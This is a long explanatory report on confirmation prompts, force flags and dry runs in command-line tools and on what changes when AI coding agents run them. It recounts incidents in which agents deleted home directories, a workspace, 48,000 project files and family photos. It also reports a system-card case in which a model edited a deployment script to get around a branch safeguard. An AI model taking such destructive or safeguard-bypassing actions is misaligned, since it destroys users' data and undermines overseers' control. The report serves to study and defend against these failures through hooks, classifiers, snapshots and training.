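# Destructive commands, confirmation prompts and force flags when AI agents run command-line tools

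## How command-line tools ask for confirmation, and what changes when an AI agent is the caller

A command-line tool is a program that people operate by typing text instead of clicking buttons. Programmers and system administrators use such tools to delete files, publish code, rent and release servers, and change databases. One command can destroy years of work, and many tools offer no way to undo it. As a safeguard, some tools print a question such as "Are you sure? (y/n)" and wait for the answer. Others stop unless the user has deliberately added an extra word to the command.

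AI agents now run the same tools. An agent consists of a language model, which writes the commands, and an agent program, which runs them and returns the output to the model. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are agent programs for software development. When an agent deletes a database, no person typed the command, and there may be nobody at the screen to answer a confirmation prompt.

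### Commands, input and terminals

A command begins with the name of a program, followed by arguments, which give the program something to work on, and options, or flags, which change how it behaves. In `rm -r photos`, `rm` is the program that removes files, `photos` is the argument, and `-r` is a flag that makes `rm` remove a folder and everything in it. Many flags have a one-letter form and a full form, such as `-y` and `--yes`. The shell is the program that reads the line and starts the tool.

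Every tool starts with three text channels: standard input for incoming text, standard output for results, and standard error for messages. When a person runs the tool, all three normally connect to the terminal, the window that displays text and passes on what the person types. But they can also connect elsewhere, as in `sort < names.txt`, where the shell makes `sort` read its input from a file instead of the keyboard.

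A tool can find out which of these situations it is in. On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, the function `isatty` ("is a TTY", an old abbreviation for a terminal) takes the number of a channel and returns 1 if the channel leads to a terminal and 0 if it does not. Other programming languages have equivalents. If standard input is not a terminal, the run is non-interactive, and nobody can answer a question. Tool designers have also used the function to infer that a person is present, but its standard description, *isatty(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, warns that a result of 1 does not necessarily mean that a human being is available.

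### Four levels of protection

Command-line tools protect data in three main ways, and some commands have no protection at all:

- A confirmation prompt, a question that the tool itself prints before acting. `gh repo delete` removes a code repository from the hosting site GitHub, and first asks the user to confirm.
- A flag required on purpose. `apt-get -y remove bash` stops with an error, because the Linux package manager APT counts `bash` as essential to the system; the removal goes through only with `--allow-remove-essential` on the line.
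- A dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. `apt-get --dry-run remove netcat` lists the packages that would disappear.
- Nothing. `oc delete project shop` deletes a project on Red Hat's OpenShift platform as soon as the user presses Enter.

In Red Hat's feature request *Confirmation prompt in CLI when running `$ oc delete`*, a customer asks for a yes-or-no question to guard against human errors such as deleting a whole project. Dry runs have a different limitation. According to the APT manual, a simulation, which is APT's dry run, does not lock the system, so the system's state can change while the simulation is running.

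In *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an open-source guide for people who write command-line tools, Prasad, Firshman and colleagues give the fullest statement of how these protections should work. They note that early Unix commands were written to be called mainly by other programs, and they argue that a tool used mainly by people should now be designed for people first. Their rule for output is "Humans come first, machines second." For dangerous actions, they describe a common convention of asking the user to type `y` or `yes` in an interactive run and requiring `-f` or `--force` otherwise.

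Prasad and colleagues match the protection a command needs to the damage it can do. Deleting a single file is mild, and a command named "delete" probably doesn't need to ask for confirmation. Deleting a folder or a remote resource, or making a bulk change that is hard to reverse, is moderate. The tool should usually ask for confirmation, and its designer should consider offering a dry run. Deleting an entire remote application or server is severe. Accidental confirmation should be difficult, so they suggest having the user type the name of the thing to be deleted. Designers should also treat an edit as severe if it destroys things indirectly, such as changing a number in a configuration file from 10 to 1 when that deletes nine things.

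Each step up this scale takes a person more effort, which gives them time to notice a mistake. That is a sensible defence against confirming without thinking. It does much less against a program that generates text, which can produce a server's name almost as easily as the letter `y`. Even at the severe level, scripts can confirm with a flag such as `--confirm="name-of-thing"`, because Prasad and colleagues also insist that a tool should never depend on a prompt.

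### Answering a question and overriding a check

That second rule exists because of automation. A script is a file of commands that the shell runs one after another, often at night or on a distant machine, and no one is there to answer a prompt. The same is true of the automated pipelines that software teams use to build and test their products, so a command that doesn't supply the answer in advance counts as a fault there. Datadog's *apt-get missing flags to avoid manual input*, a rule for checking build files, reports any `apt-get install` line that lacks `-y` or an equivalent, on the grounds that a prompt can stall the pipeline or produce an image with unintended defaults.

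Two kinds of flag let a command run without a person. An assume-yes flag, such as `-y` or `--yes`, answers the confirmation prompt in advance. A force flag, such as `-f` or `--force`, makes the tool go ahead despite a check that would otherwise stop it. Google's *CLI Guidelines*, written for the developers of ChromiumOS tools, say that `--yes` should accept the standard prompts but should not, by itself, bypass a safety check, which requires `--force`. A tool that receives `--yes` should still print each question with a made-up answer, so that the record shows what the user agreed to. Where `--force` might delete source code, Google considers it safer to offer no one-letter form, so that the user has to type the whole word.

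APT separates answering prompts from overriding safety checks. The `-y` flag answers yes to all prompts, but APT still aborts if the operation would remove an essential package, install a package whose origin it cannot authenticate, or change a package that the administrator has put on hold. An older flag, `--force-yes`, overrode all such checks at once. In version 1.1, APT's developers deprecated it in favor of four narrower flags, one each for unauthenticated packages, downgrades, essential packages and held packages. A user can now allow a downgrade without also allowing the removal of essential packages.

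Many other tools blur the distinction between overriding a problem and skipping a confirmation prompt. The *Command-line interface handbook* from PatternFly, a design system for software interfaces, has one example in which `--force` deploys a project "even if conflicts exist" and another in which it means "Skip confirmation prompts". The billing service Flexprice uses `--force` only to skip confirmation, according to its *Output and scripting*. Prasad and colleagues list both uses in a single entry for `-f`, which can remove files despite a permission problem or let a script carry out a destructive action that would normally need confirmation.

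The confusion is understandable because a safety check often takes the form of a question. Google's example of `--force` is a tool that writes a disk image without asking whether the user meant to erase the computer's built-in hard drive. In a script, both flags let a command finish where it used to stop, and the difference shows only when something is wrong. A caller who adds `--force` just to silence a question may also switch off a check that had found a real problem.

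### How an agent program runs a command

The model in an agent only proposes tool calls, and separate software carries them out (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through OpenAI's Codex. The agent program first assembles a long text containing its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, for example to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. One of the tools, `shell`, takes a command, a working folder and a time limit.

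The agent program sends this text to the model, which generates a reply. If the reply calls `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file, the program runs the command on the user's computer, appends the output to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. The model can then use the file's contents to write the next command. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user without making another call.

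Before running the model's command, the agent program may show the user a permission prompt to allow or block it. Codex's starting text includes instructions on when to ask for this permission. A confirmation prompt comes from the tool itself after it has started, when it may already have determined exactly what it will delete. Turning off permission prompts doesn't turn off confirmation prompts. In the Cursor forum thread *The cursor agent doesn't support "interactive" commands*, one user reports that the agent still hung at y/n questions with approvals off.

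The model also receives less output than a person at a terminal would see. In OpenAI's hosted version of the loop, the model sets a length limit for each command's output, and the software cuts the middle of anything longer. This saves space in long sessions, but it could remove an important line from a dry run that lists several hundred deletions.

Agent programs differ in what they connect to standard input. The documentation for Google's agent program Gemini CLI, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, describes running commands through `bash` and returning to the model the output and an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It also describes a pseudo-terminal, which is software that acts as a terminal for the tool. The interactive shell has been on by default since version 0.9.0, according to Google's *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*. In a code change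 titled *Unified execution (#3288)*, OpenAI added to Codex a similar experimental tool that keeps the session open between calls.

When an agent runs a command in a pseudo-terminal, `isatty` returns 1, so a tool that relies on this check prints its confirmation prompt whether or not a person is there to answer. In Gemini CLI, a user can switch to the running command and type an answer. If the model can send text into an open session, as Codex's reusable sessions appear to allow, it can answer the prompt itself.

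### When nobody can answer

Four things can happen when a tool needs an answer in a non-interactive run. The first is that it waits forever. *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path*, a bug report in Cursor's forum, describes a similar hang in the search tool `rg`. The agent program had connected standard input to a socket (a channel between programs) instead of a terminal, so `rg` waited for text that never came. `rg` was not asking for confirmation, but a confirmation prompt can stall in the same way if no input arrives.

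Users then look for ways to stop the stalling. In *Antigravity Issue*, a thread about Google's agent program Antigravity, a user describes the agent freezing on a command from Prisma, a database tool. One reply recommends a small wrapper script that adds `--accept-data-loss` to every Prisma command, and suggests telling the agent to use it for all database work. This stops the freeze by accepting in advance any data loss that the user would otherwise have to confirm. A Cursor user proposes the safer option of limiting each command to 60 seconds, after which the agent can try again.

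A tool can also abort when it receives no answer to its prompt. In the Docker forum thread *How to provide user input when running in non-interactive mode?*, a user runs `apt-get install netcat` inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running software, and gets the line "Do you want to continue? [Y/n] Abort." The capital Y means that pressing Enter counts as yes, but the input closed before APT received even an Enter, and APT treated that as no. In *Install certbot on nginx*, another Docker user gets the same line in an automated build, which fails with exit code 1, although the installation works when the user types Y by hand. The advice in the first thread was to add `-y`.

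Other tools fail open, meaning they go ahead without confirmation. `npm exec`, a command in the JavaScript package manager npm, downloads a package and runs it. It asks before installing anything, because a mistyped name can bring in the wrong package. When standard input is not a terminal, npm assumes `--yes`, so it skips the question in the runs where no one is watching for a typing error.

The last result is an error that names the missing flag. Prasad and colleagues recommend this one, and RustAuth, a small command-line tool, implements it in a single function. If the caller has passed `--yes`, the function returns true. If not, and standard input is not a terminal, it returns an error telling the caller to pass `--yes` or `-y`. Otherwise, it prints the question, with "no" as the default. Like an abort, this fails closed, because the tool refuses to proceed when it has neither the flag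 nor a person to ask.

One tool can contain both policies. In version 2.46.0 of GitHub's command-line tool, the code for deleting SSH keys (credentials for logging in to a server), GitHub CLI's *delete.go*, returns the error "--yes required when not running interactively". The code for deleting issues (discussion entries attached to a project), also GitHub CLI's *delete.go*, warns that deleted issues cannot be recovered and asks for confirmation only in an interactive run. Without a terminal, it deletes the issue with no warning or question. Repository deletion follows a third policy. The manual for GitHub CLI (2025) describes a `--yes` flag that has no effect unless the caller also names the repository, so that a careless command cannot delete whichever repository is open.

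Failing closed is plainly better than failing open when the caller is a script, because the script stops and its author has to decide what to do. When the caller is an agent, the agent program adds the error to the text it sends to the model, which then has the reason for the failure and the exact word that would clear the error. Prasad and colleagues compare the command line to a conversation in which the user types a command, gets an error, changes the command and tries again. They want error messages to guide the user toward the fix. An agent can go through that exchange in seconds. It can also end its turn by asking the user, but nothing in the error requires it to.

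The incidents with individual tools test the claim that the safety of destructive commands depended on a person who would pause, read and doubt, and that prompts and flags worked mainly by giving that person an occasion to do so. The claim can hold even though scripts have passed `-y` for decades with nobody present, because a person wrote each script, usually for a known target, and decided on the flag before the first run. An agent may write the command, choose the target and add the flag within the same minute. The claim could still be wrong if people at a keyboard mostly typed `y` without reading, in which case removing them has made less difference than it seems.

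## rm: a deleted home directory and a question that appears only in a terminal

The command `rm notes.txt` normally deletes the file without a confirmation prompt, and the file does not go to a trash folder. Most Linux systems use the GNU version of `rm`. Its manual page, *rm(1)* (Rubin, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2026), says only that someone might be able to recover some of the contents, "given sufficient expertise and/or time".

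### When rm asks

The Open Group (2024) publishes POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow. Under its rule, `rm` without flags asks for confirmation only if two conditions hold together: the file's permissions forbid writing to it, and standard input is a terminal. Four flags matter here:

- `-r` is necessary for removing a folder that has anything in it.
- `-f` turns off every question. It also suppresses the error message for a file that does not exist.
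- `-i` makes `rm` ask before every removal.
- `-I`, a GNU addition, makes it ask once before removing more than three files or before any removal with `-r`.

| Command | Person at a terminal | Non-interactive run |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r photos` | asks about write-protected files only | asks nothing |
| `rm -rf photos` | asks nothing | asks nothing |
| `rm -ri photos` | asks about every item | asks, and reads the answer from standard input |
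| `rm -rI photos` (GNU) | asks once | asks once, and reads the answer from standard input |

The first two rows are identical in a non-interactive run, so an agent that leaves out `-f` gives its user no extra protection, even though people have learned to fear `-rf`. In a pseudo-terminal, such as the one Gemini CLI uses, `rm` without `-f` asks before deleting write-protected files. That question would rarely come up, because people can write to most of their own files.

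The `-i` flag is the only one in the standard that makes `rm` ask for confirmation without a terminal. If standard input is empty, `rm` gets no "yes" and leaves the file alone. But The Open Group does not count a declined file as an error, so `rm` still exits with code 0, which signals success. A model that checks only the exit code would conclude that the files were deleted.

### The December 2025 deletion

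In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old code repository. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted part of the aftermath on his blog. In that passage, Claude works from the developer's log and explains that the last two characters of the command stand for the entire home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files.

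`rm` never received those two characters. The shell first splits the line at the spaces. Then it replaces a `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, unless quotation marks prevent it. Only after that does it start `rm` and pass it the finished list. On a Mac whose user is named sam, `rm` receives five items:

1. `-rf`
2. `tests/`
3. `patches/`
4. `plan/`
5. `/Users/sam/`

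The first three paths are folders inside the project. The fourth contains the project and all the user's other files. `rm` cannot distinguish a path typed in full from one the shell expanded, and `-f` had turned off its prompts. Without `-f`, `rm` would have prompted a person at a terminal before deleting write-protected files, but it would have deleted the rest without prompting.

According to Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident*, the developer lost the Desktop, Documents and Library folders and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service. Docker tells the story to promote the agent sandboxes it sells, and it reconstructed parts of the account, including the wording of the developer's request. Nobody has established why the model added `~/`. Docker offers several guesses, including that the model had learned the pattern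 from shell code in its training data.

GNU `rm` has an option called `--preserve-root`, on by default, that makes it refuse to remove `/`, the root of the file system. Macs come with a different version of `rm`, but the POSIX standard similarly requires `rm` to refuse any path that resolves to the root directory, as well as `.` and `..`, which stand for the current folder and the one above it. `/Users/sam/` is none of these. A stricter GNU setting, `--preserve-root=all`, also rejects a folder on a different storage device from its parent, such as a mounted backup disk. A home directory is usually on the same device as its parent, so this setting would normally allow its deletion too. Neither setting is designed to protect the home directory, whose contents are the hardest for a user to replace, whereas the operating system can be reinstalled.

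The developer had probably switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. The evidence for this is second-hand: on frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter quotes the developer as having had no earlier trouble with "yolo mode", a nickname for running without those prompts. Other commenters doubt that the deletion happened at all, and the only public evidence comes from the developer. But the command would cause the same deletion on any Mac where it ran.

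A permission prompt would have shown the developer the whole command. Walker, a developer who commented on the case, found that the first half looked fine and noted that anyone who had already approved `rm` in general would have had no further chance to stop it. Measurements later in this report show how often people catch such a command in a permission prompt.

People make the same mistake without an agent. *rm rf home* describes a backup script that had `~/backups` inside quotation marks. The quotation marks stopped the shell from expanding `~`, so the script created a folder literally named `~`. The person who wrote the script saw the odd folder, typed `rm -rf ~` out of habit, and deleted a server's home directory, including the keys for logging in to the server. That person was at the keyboard and still did not pause, which is evidence against attributing the whole difference to the absence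 of a person. With `rm`, a person's hesitation was the only protection against this error, and habit could override it.

### Deletions with the same root

Claude Code made almost the same mistake. Docker describes a bug report from November 2025 in which the agent had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`. The shell expanded `~` to the path of the home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

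In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly (quoted in Willison, 2026). The explanation again involves a name that the shell replaces with a path, in this case the variable `$HOME`, which normally contains the path of the home directory. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and run it without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can reach.

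The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory in August 2026 when an AI model tested a deletion safeguard on it. Agents had been filling the temporary folder `/tmp` with gigabytes of leftovers, and Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clear them. According to Guillemot's *Bad news* (2026), the model started reviewing its own design, and a safety classifier then switched the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model pointed out that a deletion might follow a link inside `/tmp` to data elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, then tested it by trying to delete the home directory, which the script failed to prevent.

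Press reports place the error one step later. In 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese account, the test passed and correctly marked the home directory as forbidden, but the clean-up step then reused the variable that still held the home directory's path. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also attributes the loss to a "variable collision", and puts it at 700 GB and a week of work. In both accounts, the model used the real home directory in a test where a throwaway folder would have done. The junk files in `/tmp` were not deleted. Guillemot recovered part of the data from GitHub and from disk fragments that Codex pieced together.

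In October 2025, Mike Wolak was reported to have lost all his files while using Claude Code on Ubuntu Linux inside Windows. The command that deleted them is unknown. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, an article on the flag that turns off permission prompts, says the log kept the command's output but not the command itself. Docker says that Wolak had not switched off the prompts and that the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root directory. The output contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`.

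Plain `rm -rf /` is an unlikely explanation, because GNU `rm` refuses it by default. `rm -rf /*` would fit better, though this is a guess. The shell replaces the star with the names of all the folders directly under the root, such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, so `rm` never receives the root directory itself. The messages do show that file permissions finally limited the damage by keeping the agent out of everything that Wolak's account did not own.

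### Windows: the quiet flag and links to other folders

On Windows, `rd /s` (`rd` is short for `rmdir`) removes a folder and everything in it, but first prompts for confirmation, whatever the files' permissions. Adding `/q`, for "quiet", turns off the prompt, so `rd /s /q` does roughly what `rm -rf` does. Unlike `rd /s`, `rm -r` rarely prompts even without an extra flag. The difference is small in scripts, because a script that has to finish unattended includes `/q`.

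An agent on Windows also often passes a command through more than one shell, and each shell has its own rules for quotation marks and spaces. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that the agent meant to delete a small temporary folder but apparently deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The agent program passed the command to PowerShell, which passed it to the older shell `cmd`, which ran `rmdir`. The user's best explanation is that the folder's name was lost or garbled along the way, so `rmdir` ran on the workspace instead. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, far longer than a small folder would need. The cause is an inference, but it suggests that a user can approve a command that names the right folder at a permission prompt while the last program in the chain receives a different one.

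A larger Windows deletion became public in September 2026. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, in a post since deleted, that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent had been repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent's code treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the file history was lost.

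No public account gives the command, and according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the deletion came from a clean-up script that the agent had written itself. `rm` is safer than a homemade script on this point because The Open Group requires it, when deleting a folder's contents, to delete any symbolic link (the Unix counterpart of a junction) and leave the target alone. The standard tools have gained such rules over decades of use, and an agent that writes its own deletion code has to get them right each time.

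### Checks that read the command

One remedy is to inspect each command before it runs. Claude Code supports hooks, small programs that it calls before taking an action and that can block the action. A simplified example from yurukusa, who publishes a collection of hooks, searches the command's text for `rm`, followed by optional flags and the start of a protected path such as `/`, `~` or `.git`.

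The December command would have passed this simplified check. The pattern matches only if the protected path comes directly after the flags, and in that command `tests/` comes next and `~/` is at the end. The same pattern blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a routine clean-up, because it matches any path that starts with `/`. The full hook covers more cases, according to its author, but it still checks the command as the model wrote it, before the shell fills in the variables. If Guillemot's script used a variable for its target, as the press reported, the destructive line may not have contained a recognizable path.

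Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a more thorough check and measured it. Their program first rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and odd quoting. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1: for what kind of action it is, for which paths it touches and whether it reads or writes there, for matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and for suspicious structure. The total is a weighted sum:

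score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The program allows a command if its total score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more. A command that scores 0.6 for its action and 0 for everything else has a total of 0.18, which falls between these thresholds. The program either blocks such commands on strong evidence from a single score or passes them to a language model for a decision. Only 23 of the 549 test commands needed the language model, and the average check took 2.32 milliseconds.

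The test set had 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. The program caught 75.91% of the dangerous ones, or 167, and wrongly blocked 0.91% of the harmless ones, or three. A plain list of 22 patterns, closer to what most hooks do, caught 17.27% and blocked nothing harmless. IBM's general safety model, Granite Guardian, caught 82.27% but also blocked 45.90% of the harmless commands, which would make an agent close to useless. When Liu and colleagues removed the path score from their program, without the language model, detection fell from 75.91% to 52.73%. So the location a command acts on is a major clue to whether it is dangerous.

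A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when most commands are harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. The program stops about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and blocks about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the program would still block about 90 harmless commands and catch at most one dangerous one. In a harder test, where the harmless commands included some that looked risky, such as deleting old temporary files, the false-alarm rate rose to between 8% and 13%. Most of these home directories were also lost during clean-up.

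The detection rate was measured on attacks, not accidents. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 208 came from two collections of attack tests, and the other 12 were well-known attack patterns. An accident like the December one looks like an ordinary clean-up with one wrong path in it, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of those their program would catch. A check on text also cannot be complete, because a model can write the same deletion in many other ways. They present their program as partial protection and say that sandboxes are still necessary.

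### Moving files to the trash, and snapshots

The other remedies are meant to make a wrong command reversible, since one will sometimes run. The simplest is an alias, a shortcut that the shell expands into another command. Cautious Unix users have long aliased `rm` to `rm -i`, but this does not help here. The shell turns `rm -rf photos` into `rm -i -rf photos`, and under the POSIX rule a later `-f` cancels an earlier `-i`. `bash` also does not expand aliases in non-interactive runs unless someone has turned them on.

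A replacement for `rm` that moves files to a trash folder is better, because whether the data survives no longer depends on the flags. One commenter in tamnd's Hacker News thread about the December case, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, blocks every `rm -rf` with a hook and has seen others redirect `rm` to a trash command. Such a replacement would probably have saved the home directory in December. The trash folder is normally inside the home directory, and the system cannot move a folder into itself, so the command should have failed with an error when it reached its last argument, the home directory. The three project folders would have been in the trash.

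This remedy covers only deletions that go through the replacement, and the script behind the September deletion might never have called it. Files in the trash also still take up disk space, so moving them there would not have freed the space Guillemot wanted until somebody emptied the trash, which deletes the files permanently.

Still, a waiting period before permanent removal has already saved data that an agent deleted. Docker retells a case in which the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to organize his wife's desktop, and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, through terminal commands that bypassed the Mac's trash. Davidov got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, regardless of which command deleted them.

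Snapshots apply the same idea to a whole disk. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can record the state of all files at one moment without copying them. When a program changes or deletes a file, the file system keeps the old data for as long as the snapshot exists. A commenter in tamnd's thread suggests taking a snapshot each time the user approves a command that changes something. This doesn't require judging whether the command is dangerous, so it would cover `rm`, a homemade script and a garbled folder name.

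The snapshots need protection from the agent, as the same commenter points out, because an agent with enough rights could delete them too. Ordinary backups have the same weakness. Another commenter has heard of people who ran `rm -Rf` by mistake and lost their backups along with the originals, because the backup drive was connected and `rm` treated it like any other folder.

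## Git: force-push, hard reset and the loss of uncommitted work

Most software teams use Git to record the history of their code. Because Git keeps old versions, mistakes are far easier to undo than with `rm`, and a programmer who throws away a week of recorded work can usually get it back. But Git can't recover work that it never recorded, and some of its commands destroy such work without a confirmation prompt.

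### Commits, branches, the working tree and the reflog

A Git repository is a folder that contains a project's files and a hidden subfolder, `.git`, with their history. The working tree is the set of files that the user opens and edits. A commit is a snapshot of those files that the user has chosen to record, with an ID, a message, a date and a link to the previous commit. A branch is a name, such as `main`, that points to one commit and moves forward whenever the user adds another.

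`git add report.py` copies the file's current content to a staging area, and `git commit` then records the staged content in a commit. If the user has never added a file, it is untracked and Git has no copy of it.

The reflog is a list, stored on the user's own computer, of the commits each branch has pointed to. Suppose `main` points to the third of three commits and someone moves it back to the first. The other two commits are still in `.git`, but no branch leads to them. `git reflog` shows their IDs, and one more command points `main` at the third commit again. By default, Git keeps the reflog entries for abandoned commits for 30 days, and its routine clean-up can delete the commits only after that.

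The reflog does not record uncommitted edits. If `report.py` contains an afternoon of uncommitted work and a command overwrites the file, that work is lost unless a text editor or a backup has a copy.

### What each command destroys

| Command | Asks first? | Needs a force flag? | What Git can bring back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git checkout -- report.py` | no | no | nothing of the overwritten edits |
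| `git reset --hard` | no | no | commits, through the reflog; sometimes staged edits |
| `git clean -fd` | no | yes | nothing |
| `git worktree remove --force` | no | only if the folder has uncommitted or untracked work | commits |
| `git push --force` | no | only if the push would drop commits from the server | commits, from any copy of the repository that still has them |

`git checkout -- report.py` replaces the file with the staged version, which is the same as the last commit if the user has staged nothing since. `git checkout .` does this to every tracked file in the current folder and below, and the newer `git restore` has the same effect. None of these commands needs a force flag, and Git cannot recover the unstaged changes they overwrite. By contrast, `git checkout main` stops if switching branches would overwrite uncommitted changes, unless the user adds `-f`. The two cases differ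 because a user who names a file is asking Git to overwrite it, but this assumes that the user remembers what is in the file.

`git reset --hard` moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes all tracked files match it. If the caller names no commit, the branch stays where it is and the command only discards uncommitted changes. Staged edits may survive in `.git`, where `git fsck --lost-found` can recover their contents but not their file names. Git runs no safety check before a hard reset, so `--hard` has nothing to override, even though it looks like a force flag. A safer variant, `git reset --keep`, stops if it would have to change a file that has uncommitted edits.

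`git clean` deletes untracked files, and Git guards it better than the other local commands. By default it refuses to run without `-f`, `-n` for a dry run, or `-i` for an interactive menu. Adding `-d` also deletes untracked folders, and `-x` also deletes files the project has told Git to ignore, which often include local settings and passwords. An untracked folder that is itself a Git repository survives unless the caller passes `-f` twice. These safeguards help a first-time user see what the command does, but they probably do little with an agent, because instructions for `git clean` nearly always include `-f` and a model that has learned from them never meets the refusal.

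A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same repository, which lets a user have two branches open at once. People who run several agents in parallel often give each one its own worktree. `git worktree remove` refuses to delete a worktree with modified or untracked files, and the error message includes the instruction to use `--force`. *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommends this kind of error message, which works well for a person, but it gives an agent the way to bypass the check along with the reason for it.

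### Two people on one branch

Git's other destructive command, the force-push, affects more than the user's own computer. Teams share work through a copy of the repository on a server, often on GitHub, and `git push` sends a branch to that copy.

Suppose Ana and Ben both work on a branch called `feature`, which has two commits, A and B. Ben pushes a third commit, C. Ana doesn't notice and corrects a mistake in B, which in Git means replacing B with a new commit, B2.

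```
Server:  A - B - C      (C is Ben's new commit)
Ana:     A - B2         (B2 replaces B)
```

When Ana pushes, Git rejects the push because the server's branch has commits that hers lacks, and the error message suggests pulling first. Running `git push --force` overrides this check and moves the server's `feature` to B2, which removes Ben's commit, C, from the branch. Ben still has C on his computer and can restore it if he notices that it's missing. If C had instead come from an agent in a temporary container that has since shut down, the last copy may be the abandoned commit on the server, which somebody has to find by its ID before the server cleans it up.

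With `--force-with-lease`, Git overwrites the server's branch only if it is still at the commit Ana's repository expects. Her repository records that commit as `origin/feature`, which is where the server's branch stood when she last contacted the server. Here the expected commit is B but the server's branch is at C, so Git rejects the push with the words "stale info" and Ben's work stays. If Ben had pushed nothing, the branch would still be at B and Ana's correction would go through.

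The check doesn't protect Ben's work if anything runs `git fetch` between his push and Ana's. The fetch downloads C and moves `origin/feature` to it, but doesn't change Ana's own branch. The expected commit and the actual commit are then both C, so Ana's push goes through and removes Ben's work, which she has never looked at. Some editors fetch in the background every few minutes. An agent can also bypass the check unintentionally if it gets the "stale info" error, runs `git fetch` as a sensible next step, and repeats the push.

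Ana can close this gap by naming the commit she expects, as in `--force-with-lease=feature:B` (with B's real ID), because a fetch does not change that value. Or she can add `--force-if-includes`, which makes Git check that her branch has at some point included whatever the last fetch downloaded. Both work only if the caller chooses to use them. A caller can also write `git push origin +feature`, where the plus sign does the same as `--force`, so a filter that searches commands for the word "force" would miss it.

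A rule on the server applies whatever command the caller types. Git servers have a setting that rejects every push that would drop commits, and GitHub blocks force-pushes to protected branches by default. Teams usually protect `main` and leave branches like `feature` unprotected because people often rewrite them.

The agent must also be unable to change the branch protection rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a simulated case in which a user asked for emergency changes to go live straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed such deployments only from `main`. The model edited the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy. An agent with a GitHub administrator's credentials could similarly switch off branch protection. Server rules cannot protect uncommitted work, because the server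 has never received it.

### Training a model to leave the user's edits alone

OpenAI has instead tried to change how the agent behaves, and has published scores for this since 2025. According to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations such as `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and `git push --force`. OpenAI also found that its Codex models attempted destructive actions more often when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. The card doesn't give a cause, but one plausible explanation is that the model mistakes these edits for errors and reverts the file to a version it knows.

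The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. A "user model" simulated a person making edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting those edits. OpenAI also built an evaluation that measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

OpenAI used the same method for the next two Codex models. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added instructions to the Codex program telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The scores in the middle column come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The scores in the last column come from a harder test in the GPT-5.4 card.

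| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Kept the user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how the method developed. The largest gain, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when OpenAI added the instructions to the Codex program, although training had already included the simulated user since at least GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even when no extra prompt tells them to be cautious, and Sol, the largest of the three, scored 0.83. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from the prompt rather than the model, but OpenAI did not measure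 the two separately.

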